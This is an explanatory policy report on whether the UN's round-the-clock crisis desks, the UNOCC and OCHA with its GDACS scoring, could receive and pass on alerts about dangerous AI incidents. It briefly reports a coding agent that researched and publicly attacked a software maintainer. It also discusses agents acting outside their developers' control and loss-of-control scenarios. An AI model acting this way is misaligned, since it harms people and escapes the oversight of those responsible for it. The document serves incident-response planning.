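# Could the United Nations' existing 24-hour crisis desks handle AI emergency alerts?

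## What must an office do to receive and pass on an AI alert?

The United Nations (UN) runs several crisis desks, which are offices that people can reach at any hour and that receive urgent news and pass it on. One is the UN Operations and Crisis Centre (UNOCC) in New York, where staff work in shifts and follow events around the world. Another is the Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA), which coordinates international relief and keeps people on call for emergencies. A crisis desk whose staff watch events continuously, in shifts, is called a watch room. If a desk is not staffed overnight, a duty officer answers urgent messages until the office opens.

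These desks developed to deal with wars, disasters and threats to UN staff. Whether they could also handle a warning about a dangerous AI system depends on what their staff must be able to do when they receive one. Chatham House, the London policy institute, gives a reason to start with existing offices. It argues that complete improvisation would probably take too long in an AI crisis, so governments should use the channels that already connect technical experts with policymakers.

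### The parts of the UN that matter

Delegates from the UN's 193 member states pass resolutions in bodies such as the General Assembly and the Security Council. Together, these resolutions form what the United Nations' *Our Work* page informally calls a work plan. The Secretary-General heads the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, which carries out the plan from New York, Geneva, Vienna and Nairobi. Under *Chapter XV* of the United Nations Charter, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, and neither the Secretary-General nor the staff may take instructions from any government. Article 99, in the same chapter, lets the Secretary-General bring to the Security Council any matter that may threaten international peace and security. ABC News (2026) reported on 4 December, in *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general as Dec. 31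 deadline nears*, that the Council had yet to settle on a successor to António Guterres, so it is unclear who will hold that power in 2027.

UNOCC and OCHA belong to the Secretariat, but the UN's specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization, do not. The Better World Campaign's *UN, Explained* counts more than 30 affiliated organisations, programmes, funds and agencies, each with its own membership, leadership and budget process. A Secretary-General who wanted a desk for AI could look for a place for it in the Secretariat, but could not simply order an agency to provide one.

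### What counts as an AI alert

An AI alert is an urgent warning from a government, company or researcher that an AI system is causing, or may soon cause, serious harm across borders. Three types cover most of what people worry about.

In the first, an AI agent acts outside its developer's control. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions on a computer, often without a person approving each one. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, describe a mild case from February 2026: a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its proposed change to a program. Nobody identified the agent's operator or the model underneath. The harm was far too small for an AI alert, but the missing names would be a serious nuisance in a large case, since a desk would not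 know whom to ring. (The UN has had its own encounter with agents, which repeatedly scanned one of its statistics websites in 2026.)

The second type is an AI-driven cyberattack that spreads. In September 2025, the AI developer Anthropic disrupted a campaign in which a group linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic could see the misuse, but the victims might not have known about it.

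The third is the theft of a dangerous model. A trained model consists largely of its weights, a large set of numbers, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The developer may notice the copying within hours but will probably never see what the thief does next, so an office that waits for proof of harm will hear about the theft too late.

### From the first call to the last

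An office handles an AI alert in eight steps: receive the alert, authenticate the sender, triage, choose recipients, relay the alert, confirm receipt, update, and close. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, illustrates several of these steps with a hypothetical American case. A developer discovers that an attacker has used its model to prepare deceptive emails aimed at electricity grid employees. Six hours later, the developer calls a government agency's emergency line, describes the attack, shares what it knows of the attacker's identity and plans, and reports that it has blocked the attacker's internet addresses.

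To receive an AI alert, an office needs a telephone line or a mailbox that somebody watches around the clock. Ortega also wants named points of contact at both ends and a short form for recording the events so far, their effects and the measures the developer has taken.

Next, the duty officer has to establish who is calling. A false report that a company has lost control of its AI model could ruin the company or start a diplomatic dispute, and a caller can now use AI to imitate someone else's voice convincingly. The simplest check is to hang up and call back on a number the desk already has. This works for a government or a large developer, but not for an unknown researcher, whose warning may still be correct.

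The office must then triage the alert by deciding whether it is genuine, how serious it is and who must hear of it first. In the grid example, choosing the recipients is fairly easy. The agency warns the grid operator, checks that the attack has not yet happened, and gives the attacker's details to the police, all inside one country. An international desk would have to find the right office in any of 193 states, day or night. It needs a contact point in each, meaning the office or person a government names to send and receive alerts at any hour.

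The office must relay AI alerts securely, because an alert may contain instructions for the attack it describes, or an accusation. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that when an incident seems to have a foreign connection, officials should use a prearranged technical channel to exchange limited evidence before anyone assigns blame in public.

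The desk must keep trying each recipient until a person acknowledges the alert, because a message may sit unread. It must also send updates, since first reports are often wrong. Ortega notes that American nuclear plants must keep telling the regulator how well their protective measures are working after the first notification. Finally, someone has to close the alert by telling every recipient that the danger has passed or never existed. Otherwise some of them will keep a system switched off for weeks because of a rumour. The case can stay open after the alert is closed. In the grid example, the agency turns to its investigation 20 days after the first call.

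### Relay and triage

Seven of these steps are demanding office work, but triage is different. Whether the UN's existing desks could handle AI alerts depends largely on whether anyone expects them to do triage.

A desk that only relays alerts sends them to those who need them without judging their technical content. A duty officer with no training in AI can do this with a good contact list and a secure line. A desk that performs triage must judge whether a developer's account of a runaway agent is plausible and whether it is worth waking a minister. For that, it needs specialists it can consult and some access to evidence.

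Relaying alerts is harder to separate from judging them than it looks. Recipients will soon learn to ignore a relay desk that forwards everything to everyone, but a desk that forwards selectively is already judging. Gomez and colleagues describe a related dilemma, in which escalating on weak evidence can cause needless alarm and discredit the whole process, while delay lets avoidable harm spread.

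Researchers have recently tried two ways to reduce how much the desk has to judge for itself. Experts can do much of the judging in advance by writing rules that a duty officer can follow at any hour, or the sender can do the judging before calling.

### Rules written in advance

Gomez and colleagues saw that no operational criteria existed for deciding when an AI incident should go beyond national handling to international coordination, so they set out to write some. They reviewed the EU AI Act, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's frontier AI law (SB 53) and the incident rules of other industries. From 27 candidate considerations, they kept those that mattered to the decision, had a precedent elsewhere and looked workable with the information people really have. The result is a flowchart of eight criteria with three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means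 international mobilisation. "Alert", which they use in a narrower sense than the AI alert defined above, means offering information or support. "Discard" means no international action.

| Criterion | What the assessor asks | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did an AI system play a part in causing the incident, and how confident is the assessor? | A confident no: discard. An uncertain no: keep the case and look for evidence |
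| 2. Scope | Does the system belong to an excluded field, such as defence? | The framework excludes no field |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Has an AI given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken the weights of a model that would greatly aid misuse, with containment unconfirmed? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to intervene in, correct or shut down a system? | Any yes: escalate at once |
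| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with another in the past 30 days (same technology), 60 days (same kind of use) or 90 days (same behaviour in different models)? | Yes: assess the incidents together |
| 5. Harm | Does the harm fall into one of ten categories, and does it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale? | Yes to both: escalate |
| 6. Spread | Has harm occurred in two or more jurisdictions? If not, is it still spreading by a route that crosses borders? | Harm in two or more: escalate. Spreading: escalate if containment needs action abroad or the harm is irreversible, otherwise alert |
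| 7. Permanence | Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences in others? | Yes: escalate |
| 8. Near miss | Did someone narrowly avert harm of level 4 or 5, through a failure that other developers' or countries' systems might share? | Yes: alert. No: discard |

The third criterion matters most for a crisis desk because it can be met before any damage occurs. The reasoning is that such cases leave little time to intervene, the likely harm is severe and perhaps permanent, and no single party can see both the danger and its effects. The criterion also directly covers two of the three types of AI alert. A generalist could apply part of it. Any duty officer can phone a developer and ask, "Can you confirm that you are able to shut it down?" But a specialist would have to judge whether a model gave "expert-level" help with a pathogen, or whether a stolen model would add much to a criminal's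 powers.

To find where the rules failed, Gomez and colleagues ran ten documented incidents and some invented variants through the flowchart. Five incidents came out as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. The cyber-espionage campaign easily qualified as escalate. The agent that attacked the software maintainer came out as alert, though a literal reader of the third trigger could argue for a higher rating because nobody had identified the operator or the model, let alone confirmed control of it. None of the ten incidents was a theft of model weights, so the trigger for that has not been tested on a real case.

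Some results suggest that the rules are not ready for night-shift staff to use. The paper excludes no field in principle, yet its test discards a case of military targeting as out of scope. It also gives different reasons for escalating a surge of sexualised deepfakes, citing the combined severity of the images in one passage and their spread across borders in another. A tired duty officer would do worse than these assessors, who were careful and had time to think.

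The paper is more useful on how to act when little is known. It defines *D*, a number between 0 and 1, as the share of a change that nobody can undo. *D* is estimated separately for four questions: whether anyone can halt the harmful process, whether the responsible party can regain control, whether engineers can restore the system, and whether society can recover. An assessor may answer the first question within hours, but the last may take years. The first decision therefore uses the highest value of *D* consistent with the first report, and assessors revise that value as evidence arrives. For a crisis desk, this means starting with a high estimate and lowering it later, which is tolerable only if the desk is good at sending updates.

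An office with a flowchart still needs the facts of the incident. Gomez and colleagues found gaps in the data for nearly every incident, most often because developers held the logs and internal assessments. Spotting a pattern across several companies would require a central body with access to reports from all of them. Even such a body would have missed one of the ten cases, a Russian influence campaign that national intelligence services, journalists and media auditors uncovered.

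### Letting the sender decide

Ortega, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, would have the developer do most of the judging. The proposal concerns American national security and draws on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research. Before releasing a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most advanced), a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakens a claim in that document would count as an incident. The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it.

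If a developer has claimed that its model cannot help a non-specialist attack critical infrastructure, and then finds the model coaching someone through an attack on an electricity substation, the claim has failed and the developer reports the incident. Ortega contrasts this trigger with the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. Staff who learn at night that someone may use their model against a water treatment plant might have no water or cyber expert on call to judge whether serious harm is plausible. A list of claims written in advance gives them something to check the event against.

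Ortega concedes that under this scheme, a developer that claims little will have little to report. The suggested remedy is for the agency to review each case before release and insist on broad claims. It remains unsettled how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim and how to treat models whose weights anyone can download. The scheme would also be harder for an international desk to use, because it depends on a government that can compel developers to write these documents, and the UN has no such power over companies.

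Existing law is slower in most cases. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident to the state's emergency office, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if the threat is imminent. A report that takes 15 days is no use to a duty officer. The 24-hour rule is closer to what an alert system needs, but the report goes to local authorities, who would have to think of telling other countries.

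### What the recipient must be able to do

A fast report achieves little if the receiving office can't act on it. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that because nobody can predict which AI crisis will come, governments should ask which abilities would help across many different crises.

They collected scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Within each class they varied three features, such as whether anyone intended the outcome, to avoid near-identical scenarios. They then rated government capabilities against each scenario. For each capability, they answered three yes-or-no questions: does the scenario call for it, could a competent government deploy it without special preparation, and would the response fail without it? They also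 scored its effectiveness and the harm it would cause, each from 1 to 3. A capability counts as "no-regret" in a scenario if the scenario calls for it, its effectiveness score is at least 2 and its harm score is at most 2.

The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so the rankings are tentative, as its members acknowledge. The paper also gives the number of scenarios inconsistently, as 28 and as 29. Even so, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, the listed capabilities closest to passing on a warning, ranked at or near the top under almost every decision rule. When the researchers counted only measures that change the outcome of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI system qualified in 32 per cent. If these findings hold up, a good relay desk would help in very many AI emergencies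 but would rarely change the outcome.

The team rated 12 of the 13 capabilities as beyond what a government could generally improvise, and some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 at once. SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and the EU AI Act's incident rules since August, and New York's RAISE Act will follow in January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that each of these reporting laws presumes a recipient that can trace the cause of an incident, contain it and repair the damage, and that a recipient with only some of the necessary abilities "may effectively hold nothing".

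That standard is too severe for a desk that only relays alerts. The desk does not need to be able to contain a crisis, provided that the governments it alerts can. The paper also does not say when to raise an alarm, so it complements the flowchart. Its least demanding advice still applies. It recommends naming a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking that working relations with developers and allied regulators exist before they are needed.

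### Six tests for a crisis desk

Six tests, drawn from the steps of the chain and the research on it, apply to any desk inside or outside the UN. A desk that triages alerts must pass all six, but one that only relays them can do without the fourth if someone later in the chain has the expertise.

1. Can people reach it at all hours? A caller on a public holiday should get a person who is free to act on the message. This is the easiest test to run, since anyone with the number can try it.

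2. Are its channels secure, and can it authenticate a sender? Ordinary email fails on both counts. The desk also needs some procedure for the credible stranger who is on no list.

3. Does it hold a current list of recipients? People change jobs and numbers lapse, so the test is a drill in which the desk rings its contact points unannounced and counts the answers. For AI the list has to include developers as well as governments.

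4. Does it have technical judgement, from its own staff or from experts on call? Written triggers reduce the need, but someone still has to interpret them.

5. Does it have the authority to receive an alert and to relay it? The two can come apart. California's law, for instance, tells the state's emergency office to restrict access to developers' reports on the internal use of their models, so an office may hold a warning that it is not free to forward. An international desk would need governments to agree in advance on what it may pass to whom.

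6. Do those who would report trust it? Gomez and colleagues observe that the early signs of most AI incidents are visible almost entirely to the developers, who have the least incentive to report them, and they doubt that developers would share the underlying data without a legal duty. A desk that cannot compel anyone depends on callers who believe that it will protect what they say and that calling will do them more good than harm. A government whose own laboratory has lost a model will make the same calculation, with rivals among the likely recipients.

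## How does the UN Operations and Crisis Centre work?

The UNOCC is the UN's general-purpose watch room, so anyone who wanted the UN to handle AI alerts would probably try it first. Its job is to give UN leaders what the organisation calls situational awareness, which means knowing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what may follow. The centre grew out of a peacekeeping office, and peacekeeping missions still supply much of its information.

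### Where the centre came from

*Improving U.N. Situational Awareness* (Willmot, 2017), a study for the Stimson Center, a policy institute in Washington, gives the history. The UN's peacekeeping department opened a Situation Centre in 1993, when the number of missions was growing quickly. Its staff kept the missions, headquarters and governments' diplomatic missions in New York in contact around the clock, and wrote daily reports from public sources and the UN's own information. When that proved insufficient, the centre added a research unit of military intelligence officers lent for free by the United States, Britain, France and Russia. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement objected that only wealthy states could lend staff for free, and the unit closed in the late 1990s.

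The UNOCC also grew out of the UN Department of Safety and Security (UNDSS), which protects UN staff and premises and had a 24-hour communications centre. The UN set up the department after a bomb at its Baghdad headquarters killed 22 of its staff in August 2003 and a review panel called for a 24-hour operations centre.

In January 2013 the UN merged the two centres into the UNOCC. The UN's offices for political affairs, public information, humanitarian relief, human rights and development contributed staff. Officials built the new centre from existing posts, so they did not need approval from governments, which had withheld it from an earlier plan for a central analysis office. But nobody guaranteed that the other departments would keep sending people. In 2017 the centre had about 30 staff, three of them analysts.

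In 2026 the UNOCC reports to two under-secretaries-general, according to a United Nations vacancy notice for a watch-room post that runs until 31 December. It reports to the Under-Secretary-General for Policy, who works in the Secretary-General's office, except on peacekeeping matters, when it reports to the Under-Secretary-General for Peace Operations. A Client Board, made up of the heads of the departments and agencies that the centre serves, provides strategic oversight. Day to day, the centre sits in an office that the political and peacekeeping departments share. A UN Peace Operations staff page, *Office of the Director for Coordination and Shared Services*, lists the UNOCC's director, George Khoury, at grade D-1, three grades below an under-secretary-general.

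The centre would presumably report an AI incident far from any peacekeeping mission through its policy reporting line, so adding AI alerts to its duties would require the support of the Under-Secretary-General for Policy. The Client Board's support would also help, because the centre has relied on other departments for some of its staff.

### A day and a night in the watch room

Peacekeeping missions must send in their daily situation reports by 05:00 New York time, Monday to Friday. Each report covers the 24 hours to midnight in the mission's own time zone. Watch officers check and summarise these reports, add news from the rest of the UN system and produce a daily report for the Secretary-General and his senior managers. They also write briefing notes for the officials who run peacekeeping. The missions' weekly reports are due by 09:00 on Tuesdays. These contain more analysis, and the Secretariat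 uses them as the main material for its weekly notes to the Security Council. *Integrated Reporting from Peacekeeping Operations to UNHQ* (2019), a UN Department of Peace Operations procedure, sets these deadlines. It was due for review in 2021, so some details may have changed.

For the rest of the day the officers look out for anything new. The vacancy notice lists their sources as public material on the internet, reports from field missions and information from member states. They track the security situation in the areas they cover, make maps, write special reports on request, and answer questions from senior managers, which often requires contacting people in the field.

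In 2019 the centre divided the world among four desks. The first covered the Middle East and North Africa, the second East and Southern Africa, the third Central and West Africa, and the fourth the Americas, Europe and all of Asia and the Pacific. This division makes sense for an office that mainly follows peacekeepers, but it is awkward for AI alerts because the fourth desk would cover almost every leading developer, including those in California, London, Paris, Beijing and Hangzhou.

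The room is quieter at night but stays open. Watch officers work shifts and take turns as duty officer at weekends, on holidays and during "silent hours", the UN's term for the time outside office hours. It is unclear how many of them are in the room overnight, or whether the duty officer is sometimes at home with a phone. This matters little to a caller as long as somebody answers, but one person can't ring 20 governments while talking to the developer.

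### One urgent report, from a mission to the Secretary-General

The UNOCC rarely has to verify urgent news from a peacekeeping mission itself, because each mission has its own crisis desk, the Joint Operations Centre (JOC), which collects news from the mission's soldiers, police and civilian staff. The UN Department of Peace Operations' governing policy, *Joint Operations Centres (JOC)* (2019), requires each JOC to have a chief, a deputy, four to six reporting officers and at least six duty officers, so that someone is always on watch. Outside normal working hours, the chief, the deputy or a senior reporting officer must also be on call. When a mission shuts down, its JOC should be one of the last offices to close.

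The JOC and the UNOCC exchange four main kinds of document:

| Document | Deadline | Who signs it off | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash report, with updates | As soon as possible after an urgent incident | Chief of the JOC | The basic facts, with a clear label on anything unverified |
| Daily situation report | 05:00 New York time, Monday to Friday | The mission's chief of staff | Events of the previous day and what the mission did about them |
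| Weekly situation report | 09:00 New York time on Tuesday | The mission's chief of staff | Trends and likely developments |
| Personnel status table | Daily, during a crisis with mass casualties | The chief of staff, as part of the daily report | How many people are dead, injured or missing, and where the others are |

The UN Department of Peace Operations uses an invented mission, UNMEK, to illustrate its situation reports. In the example, attackers fire eight mortar shells at an UNMEK camp at about 05:25 on a Wednesday. Six land inside the camp and one peacekeeper is slightly hurt. If the mission is seven hours ahead of New York, the attack happens at about 22:25 on Tuesday New York time, when the watch room is in silent hours.

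The soldiers at the camp should tell the JOC as soon as they can, ideally within an hour. The JOC may phone the UNOCC immediately with the basic facts. JOC staff then draft a flash report covering who, what, when, where, why and how, and the chief of the JOC approves it. They send it to New York by ordinary or encrypted email, depending on how sensitive it is.

The UNOCC must then get the news to the right people at headquarters, even at night. The procedure doesn't list the events that warrant waking the Secretary-General. It requires only "appropriate dissemination" to key staff, so the person on duty largely decides whom to wake. UNOCC staff may call the JOC if anything in the report is unclear. No rule requires recipients to acknowledge a flash report, which is a gap in a system that depends so much on email.

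The JOC sends updates as it learns more. In the UNMEK example, local sources suggest that young men attacked the camp because they think the mission gives them too few jobs, and the mission is still checking this. Report authors may include such a claim if they mark it as unverified. A death or serious injury would also require a separate casualty notification.

The attack would not appear in a regular report until Thursday. It happened after midnight local time, so it belongs in the daily report due at 05:00 New York time the next day, more than 30 hours after the first shell. If the attackers had struck at the same hour on a Saturday, the report would not have been due until Monday, some 54 hours later. Without the flash report, the Secretary-General might learn of the attack from the newspapers. The following Tuesday, the mission's analysts would place the attack in a wider pattern, and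 a version of their analysis might go to the Security Council. If the mission has described an incident as under investigation, a later report must give the outcome, however long that takes.

This is close to the chain that an AI alert needs, and the UN already runs it every day. It works because people at the mission, including soldiers and police officers who can recognise mortar fire, first decide whether an incident deserves a flash report. The UNOCC's staff, who are political generalists, then only have to relay the report and ask sensible questions. There is no JOC for an AI incident. The nearest equivalent is the developer's own security team, which has no duty to report to the UN and may have reasons to play the incident down. The UN also has no peacekeeping mission in the United States, China, Britain or France, so the existing reports would not normally mention a theft from a laboratory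 there.

### Who calls a crisis meeting

The UN distinguishes an urgent incident from a crisis, which is an event serious enough to need a coordinated response from across the organisation. The reporting procedure adds a more precise test, under which a crisis involves at least two of the following:

- an exceptional risk to UN staff, premises or assets
- an exceptional threat to the functioning of a UN mission or other field office
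- an exceptional threat to that mission's or office's ability to carry out its mandate
- a possible serious humanitarian impact
- possible serious violations of international human rights or humanitarian law.

The UN Department of Peacekeeping Operations' *Essential Capabilities for Crisis Management Manual*, which draws on the 2018 UN-wide crisis policy, has almost the same test but combines the second and third items.

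Most of the list concerns the UN itself, so AI incidents fit it badly. The theft of a dangerous model's weights would probably meet none of the five conditions on the night it happened. An AI-driven cyberattack that shut hospitals in three countries would clearly have a humanitarian impact, but it would need to meet a second condition. It might do so if it also damaged UN systems, or if a state had launched it in breach of international law, though nobody is likely to know on the first night whether a state was responsible. The flowchart from Gomez and colleagues would escalate both cases immediately. Senior officials could still call a meeting if they were worried enough, but a duty officer who followed the definition literally would have no reason to press them to.

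When a mission's situation is getting worse and might turn into a crisis, the UN can use a halfway stage called enhanced monitoring. Decisions still go through the normal channels, but headquarters and the mission prepare for a crisis and may agree on extra reports. A similar stage would suit a stolen AI model quite well, but the existing one applies only where the UN has a mission.

The UNOCC does not convene the crisis meeting. The Secretary-General usually delegates the response to a lead department, according to the UN Communications Group's *How to communicate in a crisis* (2017), a procedure for the UN's press offices that summarises the crisis policy then in force. The peacekeeping department leads in countries with a peacekeeping operation, and the political department leads in countries with a special political mission. In other countries, the political department shares the lead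 with the regional chair of the UN's development group. Some types of crisis also have their own coordinators. UNDSS leads on major security events and hostage-taking, OCHA coordinates humanitarian action, the World Health Organization (WHO) handles health emergencies, and the human rights office leads on grave violations of human rights law.

The lead department sets up two groups. One is a crisis management team of senior officials, led by a crisis manager, which makes the decisions. In the other, their staff work out the details under a crisis coordinator. The UNOCC supplies the room, secure communications, information systems and the latest news. Its staff act as secretariat at the meetings and then follow up to make sure people do what they promised. These services would be just as useful in an AI crisis, but they do not include deciding whether there is a crisis.

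No department in that scheme leads on AI or cyberattacks. The ordinary rule would not settle who leads either, because it depends on what kind of presence the UN has in the country concerned. The manual also assumes that the most senior UN official in the country runs the response with help from headquarters, but no UN official in California runs crisis responses. If a developer there lost control of a model, the Secretary-General would probably have to use an exception in the 2017 procedure to take charge personally, or to hand the job to the Deputy Secretary-General or someone in the Secretary-General's office. A team could then meet within hours if the people involved acted quickly, but somebody would first have to take the problem to the Secretary-General's office and persuade the staff there that it was their responsibility.

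### Calls from outside the UN

Governments can reach the watch room through their permanent missions, the embassies to the UN that nearly every member state has in New York. According to the vacancy notice, the room's officers use information from member states and, when necessary, act as a point of contact between headquarters, the field and permanent missions. So a government that had lost track of a dangerous model could have its diplomats call the UNOCC, which could pass the message to senior officials. That first call would not need a separate treaty or agreement.

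Companies and independent researchers cannot report to the centre in the same way. A JOC may contact organisations outside the UN to gather news about its own area, and watch officers read what companies publish. But the published procedures cover messages from missions, UN agencies and governments. They don't specify what an outsider should send or how a duty officer should handle it. If a security engineer at an AI company rang at 02:00 on a Sunday to report that someone had copied the company's best model, a good watch officer would take notes, ask for a callback number and look for a superior. A less confident one might suggest trying the FBI, which would be good advice for the first hour or so.

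The UN also appears to have no public procedure for AI alerts or for cyber incidents outside its own systems. The reporting procedure gives election results, air crashes, Ebola outbreaks and earthquakes as examples of events that may justify a flash report, but no computer incidents. The list is open-ended, however, so a mission whose radio network failed because of an AI-driven attack could send a flash report.

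The absence of the word "AI" might not matter much for the later steps of the chain, such as relaying the message and arranging the meeting. The foreword to the crisis manual argues that because nobody can predict the next crisis, it is more efficient to prepare the abilities that any crisis would call for. Mengesha and colleagues reasoned in the same way about governments. On this view, an office that can find the right people at night and bring them together does not need a separate plan for each hazard. The argument is weaker for the first few minutes, when the duty officer has to recognise that an unfamiliar message is urgent. The manual's 16 headings include leadership, mass casualties and support for families, and the closest to an AI incident is "Information & Communication Technology".

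### What the Stimson study found in 2017

The best independent account of how the UNOCC has performed is Willmot's study, which is nearly ten years old. Between October and December 2016, she visited ten countries and territories, including Colombia, Lebanon and South Sudan, and talked to people in the UN and in national delegations. She also drew on wide reading and a workshop in New York in April 2017. The British government supported the project. Willmot had worked in the old Situation Centre and helped to set up the UNOCC, so she was not a detached observer, although this makes her criticism of it more convincing. Her study is good evidence of how UN departments dealt with one another, but she did not time any alerts, so it is not good evidence of how fast a warning travelled.

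Willmot listed 22 offices and groups at headquarters level, in New York, Geneva, Vienna and Rome, that played a significant part in situational awareness, and 13 of them did nothing else. UNDSS assessed threats to staff, the World Food Programme had an early-warning unit, UNICEF had an emergency operations centre, and the economics department tracked the world economy. Many did good work for their own departments, but Willmot found that they did not form a system. Some competed with one another and were reluctant to share what they knew, and very little analysis combined, say, political and humanitarian information.

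The UNOCC was supposed to help with this. Willmot judged it had succeeded at watching events around the clock, reporting current news and supporting crisis management. Senior officials valued the daily notes because they gave everyone the same facts each morning. The centre had done much less well at joint analysis, because other departments did not always cooperate, it had no authority to make them, and three analysts were too few. Some colleagues also thought it was still too close to the peacekeepers.

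She found a second weakness in the links between information and decisions. Senior officials met regularly in an Executive Committee and a Deputies Committee but seldom began with a joint briefing on the facts, so they could spend much of a meeting trying to establish what was happening. A monthly review of the world's regions was meant to give early warning, but it covered many countries in a short time and produced no written analysis that others could use.

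For AI alerts, the second weakness is more worrying. A relay desk can function to some extent despite fragmentation, since it can pass on a developer's warning without first getting six departments to agree on what it means. But if nobody is responsible for calling a meeting about the warning, it can reach everyone's inbox and still lead to no action.

Willmot's history also describes an early-warning project that the UN's humanitarian department began in 1995, which tried to monitor more than 100 countries with a very small staff. The staff were soon overwhelmed by information, and the project had not issued a single early warning of armed conflict when the department closed it in 1998. Asking a few watch officers to search the world's news for signs of AI trouble would probably fail in much the same way. Having them take calls from people who already know about the trouble is far more realistic.

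Willmot's main remedy was a network of information and analysis centres under a new senior adviser to the Secretary-General, who would brief the Executive Committee every week. The UNOCC's present chain of command includes no such adviser. In 2017 the centre was part of the Secretary-General's office. It still reports there, but is now based day to day in the office shared by the political and peacekeeping departments. Its official tasks include helping the UN to analyse problems and make decisions across departments, as Willmot wanted, but there seems to be no later independent study of whether it does so. There is also no recent public count of its staff, and any extension of the advertised post depends on funds, according to the vacancy notice.

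### Reach, channels and recipients

The UNOCC does well on the first of the six tests, whether people can reach it at all hours. In 2019 each of the four desks had a landline, a mobile phone, a mailbox and a direct line that did not go through the UN switchboard. The UN declassified the list in October 2022, so anyone can look up the numbers, though some may be out of date. Under the reporting procedure, the duty officer can also pass on a flash report without waiting for a superior's approval. There are no obvious public figures for how often the centre tests its lines or how quickly staff answer, though a few unannounced weekend calls would be an easy way to check response times.

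The centre's channels work well for people inside the UN but poorly for everyone else. Missions can send encrypted email, and the centre has a secure telephone line. Situation reports are confidential by default and go into a restricted database, which in 2019 staff opened with their ordinary UN email password. That was rather weak protection for anything as sensitive as the method of a new cyberattack, though the UN may have improved it since. Watch officers mostly rely on familiarity to authenticate messages, because they deal with the same JOCs every day and have their numbers. They could check a government's message by calling its permanent mission back. A company would have no account on the UN's systems and no established contact at the centre, and an independent researcher would be in an even weaker position.

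The UNOCC falls furthest short on the third test, a current list of recipients. Its regular readers are UN staff in the Secretary-General's office and the departments for peacekeeping, political affairs, security and logistics, and it can find the right person among them at night. It reaches governments through their permanent missions, whose diplomats are good at finding people but can seldom disconnect a server themselves. Nothing in the published procedures suggests that it has a list of national contact points for AI or of developers' emergency numbers. A duty officer who needed Brazil's cyber agency at 03:00 would probably have to wake a Brazilian diplomat in New York, who would call the foreign ministry in Brasília and ask who there knew the right number.

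## How does OCHA raise the alarm in an emergency?

Unlike the UNOCC, OCHA has a working connection to the government offices that deal with disasters. It also receives automated warnings. When an earthquake strikes or a cyclone forms, computers estimate how bad it will be and send out an alert, often before anyone has called OCHA. An AI incident would not trigger these alerts, so OCHA would have to rely on its other methods, which are slower and depend on somebody asking for help.

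### Who runs the automatic alarm

The Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System (GDACS) began in 2004 as a joint project of the European Commission, OCHA and the UN's satellite centre, UNOSAT. OCHA runs its online platform for responders, UNOSAT coordinates its satellite mapping, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) calculates the alerts. *Multi-hazard Early Warning System*, by JRC scientists Masante, Barantiev and colleagues (2025), explains the methods.

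GDACS covers earthquakes, tsunamis, tropical cyclones, volcanoes, floods, droughts and wildfires. It sends automatic messages for the first three, while the other four need more human work. Every event gets a colour, usually based on a score from 0 to 3:

- Green (below 1): international aid is unlikely to be necessary.
- Orange (1 to 1.99): some international aid may be necessary.
- Red (2 to 3): international aid is likely to be necessary.

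The colour therefore does not measure the size of the event. A strong earthquake under an empty desert is green.

### From shaking ground to a colour

For earthquakes, GDACS starts with a "shakemap", usually from the United States Geological Survey (USGS). This map shows how hard the ground shook in each place, using the Modified Mercalli scale, where VII means "very strong". Software lays the shakemap over a population map and counts the people at each level of shaking.

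GDACS publishes the formula that comes next. Each person at intensity IX counts as 10, each person at VIII as 1 and each person at VII as 0.1. The total is the scaled population, *P*, and the first score is:

raw score = −0.59 + 0.53 × log₁₀(*P*)

GDACS then adds or subtracts up to one point depending on how deadly comparable earthquakes in the affected country have been since 2006, with a more detailed adjustment for countries that have had several. It multiplies the result by a factor for how well the country can cope with a disaster, from 0.5 for Switzerland to 1.5 for South Sudan.

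Suppose an earthquake exposes 500,000 people to intensity VII, 150,000 to VIII and 20,000 to IX. The earthquake and the two countries below are invented, but the formula is real.

| Step | Country A: weak buildings and services | Country B: strong buildings and services |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled population | 50,000 + 150,000 + 200,000 = 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Raw score | −0.59 + 0.53 × 5.60 = 2.38 | 2.38 |
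| Correction for past earthquakes | 0, leaving 2.38 | −0.5, leaving 1.88 |
| Coping factor | × 1.2 = 2.9 | × 0.6 = 1.1 |
| Colour | Red | Orange |

Before the coping factor is applied, an initial score above 2 corresponds to more than 100 casualties, and a score between 1 and 2 corresponds to between 10 and 100. To avoid underestimating emergencies in rich countries, an event with an initial score above 2 must have a final score of at least 1, which makes it at least orange.

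Because the formula uses a logarithm, errors in the population count have little effect on the score. Halving *P* lowers the raw score by only 0.16, and raising the score by a full point takes about 77 times as many people. Errors in location are more dangerous. Masante and colleagues warn that a 40 km error in the first estimate of the epicentre can change the alert level, since it may move the estimated area of worst shaking from farmland to a city.

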